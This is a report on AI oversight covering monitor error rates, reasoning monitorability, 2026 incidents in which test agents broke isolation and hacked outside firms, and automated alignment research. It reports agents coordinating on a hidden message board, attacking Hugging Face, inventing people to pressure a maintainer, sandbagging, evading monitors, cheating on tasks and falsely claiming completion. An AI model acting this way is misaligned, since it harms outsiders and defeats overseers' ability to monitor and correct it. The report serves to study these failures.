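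Nobody has shown that this happened with o3, and I think some real improvement is more likely than none, given how large the fall was. But the test can't separate the two explanations unless the researchers know what the model believed about its situation. They relied on its written reasoning for that, and the reasoning may not stay readable or complete in later models. More generally, training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide the behaviour the monitor looks for instead of giving it up.

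### Where the answer key runs out

All of these experiments depend on somebody knowing the right answer. People worry most about an AI whose work nobody can check, but an experiment can only imitate that case by hiding a known answer from the judge. Maths problems are an easy version of it, because a wrong solution contains a definite error that a critic can point to. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be much harder to catch in questions of value or judgement.

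The gap in ability between the judge and the judged is also imitated. In most of these studies, both are language models built in similar ways, a generation or a size apart. A much more capable system might fail, or deceive, in ways that today's models don't. The fitted lines in Engels's study would not reveal this, because using them to predict how such a system behaves means assuming that the pattern among existing models continues.

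In laboratory experiments, models usually misbehave because researchers instruct them to. Kenton and colleagues instructed their solver to give wrong answers, but the rewards soon trained it to ignore the instruction. They call this a relatively mild test. A harmful goal that a model had developed during training might be harder to remove, and the model would have an incentive to behave well whenever it detected a test.

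Even the most practical finding depends on having an answer key. Kenton and colleagues could see when training stopped improving their solver's maths and started improving its ability to earn high scores from the judge, because they could compare its answers with the correct ones. A developer training a model to do open-ended research would have no answer key, so they would see only the rising rewards and could not tell when to stop.

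## How AI monitors perform in use

Developers who run a monitor on live traffic don't have the correct label for each case, so they estimate misses from small collections of known dangers and false interventions from samples of ordinary use. Few publish everything needed to work out whether a monitor does more good than harm.

### Screening for weapons requests

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "constitutional classifiers" to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. It also reports that this version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

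Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor system. A probe, a tiny classifier that reads the model's internal computations, checks every exchange as the model writes. It passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their two scores to decide whether to refuse. In a trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It needed 3.5% of the extra computing the previous generation used.

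The drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the improvement, because the first figure comes from conversations and the second from single queries. When Cunningham's team measured the previous generation on live queries, it refused 0.073% of them, and two experimental designs refused slightly less than the final one. The final design's main improvement was that it needed less computation.

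Nobody has published how many of the refusals were correct. A rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million queries. All 500 could be correct if one query in 2,000 really sought help with a weapon, but at least 400 would be false interventions if only one in 10,000 did. Paid testers attacked the system for about 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness, which shows that it is hard to beat, but the figures on misses don't include how many real attempts succeed.

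Cunningham and colleagues also found that two separate classifiers gave more similar scores than the probe and a separate classifier did. Combining the probe with a small classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. Similarly, Yang's filter and AI judge worked better together than two judges did.

### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user's permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that makes most of these decisions instead. Reading files and editing inside the project folder need no approval. For anything riskier, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

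When the monitor blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system brings in a person. If the agent is running unattended, the system ends the task instead.

The classifier has a quick first stage that errs towards blocking, and a second stage that reasons about whatever the first one flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
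|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The false-block rates come from 10,000 real actions in Anthropic employees' sessions. The miss rates come from only 52 real dangerous actions, so the true miss rate for the two stages together could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Employees had refused those 52 actions or somebody had flagged them afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangers nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

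With 83% detection and 0.4% false blocks, whether the classifier meets the break-even condition from the earlier section on fallible monitors depends on what share of the actions reaching it are dangerous.

| Dangerous actions per million | Dangers caught | False blocks | Highest acceptable cost of a false block, as a share of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 830 | 4,000 | 1/5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 4,000 | 1/480 |
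| 1 | 0.83 | 4,000 | 1/4,800 |

Anthropic hasn't published that number, so no firm conclusion is possible. Uncertainty about how many dangers the classifier misses matters much less, because even if it missed 30% of them, the limit in the middle row would only tighten to about 1/570.

The classifier probably still does more good than harm, because a false block usually leads to just one retry. If a retry wastes 10p of time and computing, the classifier is worth having even at one dangerous action per million, as long as the average dangerous action does more than about £480 of damage. A false block wastes more when it ends an overnight job. Anthropic says that the classifier once stopped Claude from killing processes across roughly 2,000 computing units and deleting training jobs that were using hundreds of processors.

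The second stage looks sensible on the same test. If ten of every million actions were dangerous, running the first stage alone would catch one more of those ten but block about 81,000 more safe actions.

The number of blocks doesn't show how many were correct. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about selected customers, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't hold up legitimate tasks. But if a classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe actions, a session with 26 checked actions, all of them safe, has about a 10% chance of including a false block. Gusto's blocks could therefore have been nearly all correct or nearly all mistaken.

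### The person the classifier replaced

People who get too many permission requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, which resembles Norman's example of dedicated workers propping open a locked door.

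To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. In each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

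Using both the classifier and these testers would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, very little more than the classifier alone. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of those it blocked, so the commands that were hard for the classifier were also harder for people.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands either side blocked in this study, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and Vorwerck quotes a Gusto engineer who switches out of auto mode for that kind of work.

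Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved the actions, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the job, and an AI model graded the harm.

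Outside tests have had mixed results. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the classifier. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hostile instructions hidden in web pages and other material could hijack the agent. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so nearly all of the protection came from the models' own resistance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended more on its monitor, which cut the share of successful attacks from 19% to 5.8%.

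BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports much worse results, in a secondhand summary of a stress test that used deliberately ambiguous instructions. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. It therefore stopped 19% of the bad actions and 20% of the good ones, which is no better than blocking at random. Some actions skipped the classifier by design, but the pattern was the same in the category it does check. Another Claude model labelled the actions and people verified the labels, though reasonable people might disagree about what an ambiguous instruction permits. Still, the result fits Anthropic's finding that the classifier has trouble judging consent.

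Auto mode also changes how people use the agent. Vorwerck says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. In the experiment, people let through 86% of dangerous commands and the classifier let through 11%. At those rates, users would have to give the agent work with nearly eight times as many dangerous actions before more got through than when people did the checking. Nobody has published how much riskier the work has become.

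### OpenAI's watch on its own agents

A monitor that judges one action at a time can miss a harmful plan whose steps each look harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff tried out a model built to work alone for long periods, saw unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed, and paused access. OpenAI then added a monitor that reviews the whole session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm.

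The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less. When staff replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command did no harm because it timed out, which is a weak reason to call it low severity. OpenAI gives no rates for misses or false alarms.

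OpenAI described a larger monitoring scheme in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), after its agents had broken into an outside company's systems. Its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. Error rates don't measure this kind of gap, because they count only mistakes on activity the monitor was connected to.

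The new scheme covers all such training and testing for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and works in steps:

1. Small classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time.
2. They pass possible problems to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the actions, the written reasoning and the course of the whole session.
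3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern.
4. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

The last rule accepts more false interventions to avoid misses, which makes sense when a pause delays research and a miss could harm outsiders. But an agent could keep working for about an hour before anyone stops it, so even a correct alarm might come too late to prevent harm.

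OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. That is far more than Anthropic's weapons classifiers use, probably because OpenAI's monitors have to process long sessions.

The top level on OpenAI's severity scale for misbehaviour marks an action that seems to be part of a broader harmful plan. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitor has assigned that level only in false alarms and artificial tests. This could be because such plans are very rare or because the monitor fails to detect them. Either way, staff who have seen only false alarms at the top level may find it hard to take the next alert seriously.

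| Monitor | Published miss rate | Published false-intervention rate | Added computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2026 weapons classifiers | None for real use | None, only 0.05% total refusals | 3.5% of the previous generation's overhead |
| Claude Code auto mode | 17% on 52 real cases | 0.4% | "A small number of extra tokens" |
| OpenAI's agent monitoring | None | None | About 20% |

The developers measured everything in this table themselves.

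### Refused defenders and interrupted work

A monitor that wrongly intervenes in security work can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Someone defending a hospital's network has to find its weaknesses before an attacker does, and both may ask for help in the same way. If the monitor refuses the defender's request, the weakness may go unfixed.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the checks on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and perhaps tasks with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users may be able to review a paused action and continue. For businesses that run the model through their own software, the task stops, so a false alarm disrupts their work more. OpenAI expected the checks to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants.

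Monitors can also wrongly flag requests from biologists and chemists. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless science requests more often than the separate classifiers did. They don't say how much more often, or how many researchers the finished system blocks.

The developers' main reply is trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities that the public version refuses. OpenAI is starting with a small group of testers for advanced security work and will then expand access through the Daybreak Blue programme. Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes comparable schemes at Anthropic and Google. This is better than loosening the filter for everyone, because a person's identity and employer can help distinguish a legitimate request from a harmful one with the same wording. How much harm it removes depends on who is admitted, and OpenAI's announcement gives no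 figures for applications, rejections, waiting times or successful appeals. A scheme that admits large security firms within days but leaves out lone technicians at small hospitals would still block many of the people who need it.

### Astra's harder-to-read reasoning

Much of this monitoring depends on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the new model Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to detect Astra's misbehaviour from what the model reveals. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and has more control over what it writes there. Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%.

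Astra can also do more without writing out any reasoning, and the monitor then has only Astra's actions to check. The system card cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the tasks a model can complete this way may have become about ten times longer.

Monitors can detect some dangers, such as the deletion of a database, from a model's actions alone. Actions are much less useful for telling whether a model did poor safety research on purpose or simply found it hard. Astra could underperform on tests without being caught when OpenAI instructed it to, and it could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes OpenAI as saying that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as very worried that Astra is already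 doing so on safety tasks it doesn't like, though this is his concern rather than a finding.

Giving the monitor the actions as well as the reasoning doesn't fully make up for the loss of monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's statement that Astra is also significantly less monitorable than Sol when the monitor has access to everything.

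OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's work, and its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra, compared with 73 for Sol. This drop is hard to interpret because the monitor identified misbehaviour by judging the models' written reasoning. If it caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 37% of Astra's, the flags would have fallen by about the same amount even if both models had misbehaved equally often.

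Some of the improvement is probably real, because Astra also did better on tests that score actions. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult security puzzles and planted a forbidden target nearby. Sol attacked the target in 55% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only a narrow set of situations.

Developers can accidentally damage monitoring that relies on a model's written reasoning. For instance, a software mistake could make training rewards depend on the reasoning text, and the model could learn to hide its plans. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct pressure of this kind affected Astra. However, it found that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers. This hadn't happened with earlier models, and it accompanied a growing ability to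 work without written reasoning. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, so it can't yet be sure that the next model's training will avoid the same damage.

Some people suspect Astra's looped architecture, which runs the same part of the network several times and so can do more work before any text appears. Forkast links this to less readable reasoning, while OpenAI is "quite confident" that it doesn't explain the increase in control. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

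OpenAI says that if future models show similar declines, it will probably soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is looking into alternatives, including monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. In the meantime, it calls the model's own alignment the main protection and monitoring an additional layer. But OpenAI also relies on monitoring to measure alignment, so if a model is harder to monitor, there is weaker evidence that either protection works.

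## AI safety tests that harmed outside parties in 2026

Like monitors, pre-release tests are safeguards that can go wrong. Developers test a model's hacking skills to find out what protections it needs, and they usually switch off its filters first because the filters would hide what it can do. The model therefore has the fewest restraints before its developer fully knows its abilities. In 2026, AI agents targeted outside people and organisations during tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

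### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep them apart. But according to OpenAI's technical report, they shared an internal service for installing software. The service had flaws that nobody knew about, and the agents used it to reach the internet and each other.

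METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used someone's account at a third company to store credentials and attack tools.

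Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The agents had already found a way to work out the hidden codes, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that many agents kept attacking for days after they had the right code, which fits better with METR's explanation. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not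 have prevented the attack.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. After finding that somebody had taken control of the service, staff rebuilt it and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

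Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July, nine days after they first broke in and nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw the behaviour.

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises these missed warnings. The June alarm supports that reading, because the monitor detected something real and people who could have stopped the test let it continue.

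### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins at real organisations. They occurred across six runs, the earliest in April.

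The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which measure whether a model can break into a fictional network and find hidden information. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and Claude did have internet access.

Each incident involved a different model:

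- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it broke into the real company's systems, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. Early on, the model had reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
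- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it realised that the system had nothing to do with the exercise, it stopped.

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, halted its cyber tests the same day, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. The earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed anything either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July.

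### AISI's open connection

AISI wanted to compare a new simulated network with one it already used, so it ran seven models on the two networks, 122 times in total. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools and have the same resources as a human attacker. It did not expect them to use the connection against real people.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. An agent also left public notes offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had set up.

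AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI acted much faster than OpenAI or Anthropic, but the agents had already been misbehaving for up to three days, and no monitor covered the test itself.

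These actions also followed warnings. On 21 July, four days before the first of them, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability, and OpenAI made its disclosure the same day. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

### Faulty tests and faulty models

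Anthropic considers its three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description fits the internal research model, which acted on false information and stopped when it learned the truth, although Anthropic would have liked it to stop sooner. The description is less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that models continued after recognising a real system because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but in its detailed account it describes that reasoning in only two of Opus 4.7's four runs.

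The newest of the three models behaved best. Anthropic considers this encouraging but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

AISI also made mistakes in its set-up. Some of its instructions misled the agent into believing that it had to go beyond the rules to solve the challenge. But in other runs the agent had everything it needed for the intended solution and still acted against outsiders, so the faulty instructions can't fully explain its behavior.

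OpenAI's set-up was at fault because it included impossible tasks, relied on isolation that failed, and had no monitor reading the agents' reasoning. The model also had faults, some of which came from training. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing the systems around them. It also found that this probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model.

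One agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Other agents read the message board and refused to take part. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may be true of its aims, but Hugging Face still had intruders in its systems. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

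Either better isolation or better behaved models would have largely protected the outside parties, but both safeguards failed. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and when they had more time to reason. Testers choose hard tasks, generous time limits and disabled filters to find out the most a model can do, but these choices also make both safeguards more likely to fail. Testers can avoid some of this danger without making a test less informative, for example by removing impossible tasks or rewarding an agent for reporting that it is stuck.

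### Why nobody can calculate an incident rate

| Tester | Runs or agents | Number that acted against outsiders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| AISI, all models | 122 | 10 | 8% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| OpenAI | Tens of thousands | About 700 | Perhaps 1% to 3% |

AISI's overall share is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but neither figure is the chance that a typical test will harm somebody. Anthropic's total covers all runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and the company doesn't report how many had the same misconfiguration as the six runs. If only 1,000 did, the six would be 0.6% of them. AISI's runs weren't independent, because some agents continued work that others had started. OpenAI's 700 agents could count as 700 incidents or as one.

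Calculating a rate for the whole industry would require knowing how many similar tests every developer and institute ran, and nobody publishes that. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler pointed out that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. If disclosures doubled next year, the tests might have become more dangerous, or developers might have run twice as many tests.

The number of runs checked also matters. Anthropic found its incidents only because it looked for them, and AISI is still auditing its older tests. A developer that reports no incidents may not have looked, or may have run too few tests to expect any. At Anthropic's rate, the chance of at least one incident in 1,000 runs would be only about 4%.

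### Pauses, stricter isolation and outside review

All three organisations halted the tests involved. OpenAI also shut down the internal model behind most of the attack, locked away the files needed to run it and delayed other training. It now runs untrusted code in more isolated environments and is building tools to halt a given type of test across the company. It is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert. It has also expanded the training rewards for models that recognise a broken task and ask for help or stop.

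Anthropic plans to monitor its test transcripts continuously and apply stricter checks to the firms that run tests for it. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, adds that the company paused AI training. AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. It is also introducing monitors that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during tests.

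OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This may overstate the monitor's ability, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. Staff also received an alarm in June and let the test continue. Under a new rule, they should pause the work unless they can show an alert is false, which may therefore help more than the better monitor.

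Outside review has begun, but it has been limited. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

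OpenAI also set the scope, which left out the warnings in May, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. The review is therefore good independent evidence of what the agents did, but not of whether OpenAI should have stopped them earlier. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder, investigators would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's remedies would reliably address it. METR has also discussed reviewing the incidents at Anthropic and AISI.

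### Whether the tests did more good than harm

In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. That makes it hard to believe the attack was a stunt to show off powerful models, a possibility some commentators raised about the incidents, according to Pinsent Masons.

The usual defence of the tests is that they exposed behaviour that would otherwise have appeared after release. AISI says it exists to find such behaviour before more capable models are in wide use. It had never before seen AI systems act so independently and deceptively in the real world without specific prompting, and it is valuable to know that they can.

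But the developers' evidence suggests that ordinary users might not have encountered much of this behaviour. OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. It found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did. If so, the tests mostly showed what models do without those protections. The results still matter because people may find ways around the protections, and OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to be similarly capable soon.

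The harm also has to be compared with what a better contained test would have caused. Anthropic gained nothing from a connection it didn't know was open, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents offline. In September, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. The simulations showed much the same kind of behaviour as the July incident without exposing a real maintainer to it.

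A model may behave differently in a simulation if it believes nothing there is real. Mythos 5 published its malicious package after deciding that it was in a simulation, so an attack on a simulated target doesn't prove that a model would knowingly attack a real one. Good behaviour in a simulation is also weak evidence, because a model may recognise that it is being tested, as researchers saw with o3. Testers therefore have a reason to keep some realism, including some internet access, but not to leave the connection unmonitored. AISI could have let its agents download tools while a monitor held any message or code meant for an outsider until a staff member approved it.

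## Using AI systems to do the safety research on their successors

METR's reviewers used AI agents to help investigate a single incident. Automated alignment research would give AI the much bigger job of working out how to make the next generation of AI safe and helping judge whether it is. If that judgement is wrong and people believe it, the research could lead them to release the system it was meant to protect them from.

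### From Agent 0 to its successors

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AISI, sketch the plan as a chain of handovers:

1. Developers build Agent 0, which can write code, run experiments and design tests, and they confirm that it is not scheming.
2. Copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on ways to make Agent 1, a somewhat more capable system, safe.
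3. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
4. If the risk looks low enough, developers put Agent 1 to work, including on the assessment of Agent 2.
5. People hand over more of the research with each generation, and hand over the main responsibility once agents do all of it better than they can.

At first, people choose the research directions and decide what the results mean. Later, the agents propose directions, invent the measures of success and write much of the assessment, while people act more like a funding body that reviews its grants. The chain depends on the first agent, Agent 0, which could sabotage the research on Agent 1 if it were scheming. Each assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge the new agent's research, since the next assessment will rely on that research.

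### Why researchers want to try it

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued for a version of this in 2022. He thought that people don't have to solve alignment for every future AI at once if they can build a system good enough to help them find better techniques, and that making the next model safe is much easier than making a superintelligence safe. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), OpenAI then set up a team to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem within four years.

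Leike also told 80,000 Hours that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. If that holds for most safety research, a few people could supervise many agents.

Philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the fullest case for this approach in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He thinks people may not be able to do enough safety research in time if AI advances quickly. He would start by automating experimental work, because results give some feedback and people can judge its quality fairly well. He would then use what that work produces to help with the more conceptual problems. Carlsmith believes "we have a real shot" but sees many ways to fail.

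Safety research done only by people would probably fall behind, because AI already speeds up the research that makes models more capable. This is a strong argument for using AI systems to do safety research on their successors.

### Convincing assessments that are wrong

The plan could fail because an agent sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to make the next agent safe. In the second case, people would at least know that they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues focus on a third possibility, in which no agent is scheming and the research looks good but contains serious errors that nobody notices.

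The argument starts by distinguishing crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. People can still do some fuzzy tasks well. Nearly everyone can recognise a bus in a photograph, though hardly anyone can write down exact rules for doing so. The problem arises with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

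Alignment research has many such tasks because researchers can't directly measure what they care about. They can't put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm to see what it does. Instead, they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they can infer about the real system from a good result.

Human scientists make errors of judgement too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues reply that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their errors, because a mistaken assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous AI before anyone finds the mistake. This argument is persuasive for sudden, irreversible failures but less so for milder ones, since developers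 do learn from the misbehaviour of models already in use.

An assessment can go wrong through an output-level failure, where an individual piece of research reaches a false conclusion, or an aggregation-level failure, where each piece is sound within its scope but somebody combines them badly.

To see how badly, suppose that Agent 1 is equally likely to be scheming or not before any research. Ten papers then report reassuring results, each of which is three times as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to

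1 / (1 + 3¹⁰) = about 1 in 59,000.

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, that the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the results would look equally reassuring whether or not the agent is scheming. The chance that the agent is scheming is then about 9%, more than 5,000 times higher. Another ten papers based on the same theory would hardly change that figure. An assessor who overlooked the shared theory would be badly overconfident, even if nobody had misreported a result.

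People could make all these mistakes without any help from AI. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why mistakes in AI-generated research may be harder to catch:

- Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people miss.
- Agents make strange mistakes. One might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which could tip off the model taking the test. Human reviewers may not think to look for this.
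- Copies of an agent share their training and internal settings, so their errors are probably more alike than those of different people.
- Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and the connections between studies become harder to trace.
- Making a superintelligence safe may require arguments that no person can follow.

Current agents already oversell their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can catch many such errors fairly easily today. The paper gives good reasons to expect worse errors but does not estimate how often reviewers would miss them.

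### Two ways to train a better researcher

If people's ratings are wrong on the hardest tasks, training an agent on more of those ratings won't fix the problem. Bowkis and colleagues consider two alternatives.

The first is to train the agent on a similar task that people can check, and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then be asked to design new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the agent learns to predict a flawed measure. Somebody would also have to judge the new tests to find out whether the skill had carried over, and judging them was the original difficulty. A detailed theory of how AI systems generalise would avoid this problem, but nobody has one yet.

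The second is scalable oversight, which could break a hard judgement into easier ones. This helps even if some of the smaller questions are difficult, as long as they are easier than the original. Combining the answers is the harder step, because a safety assessment draws on many uncertain answers that depend on one another, whereas the debate experiments described earlier mostly had one right answer per question. Bowkis and colleagues know of no existing method that combines such answers well.

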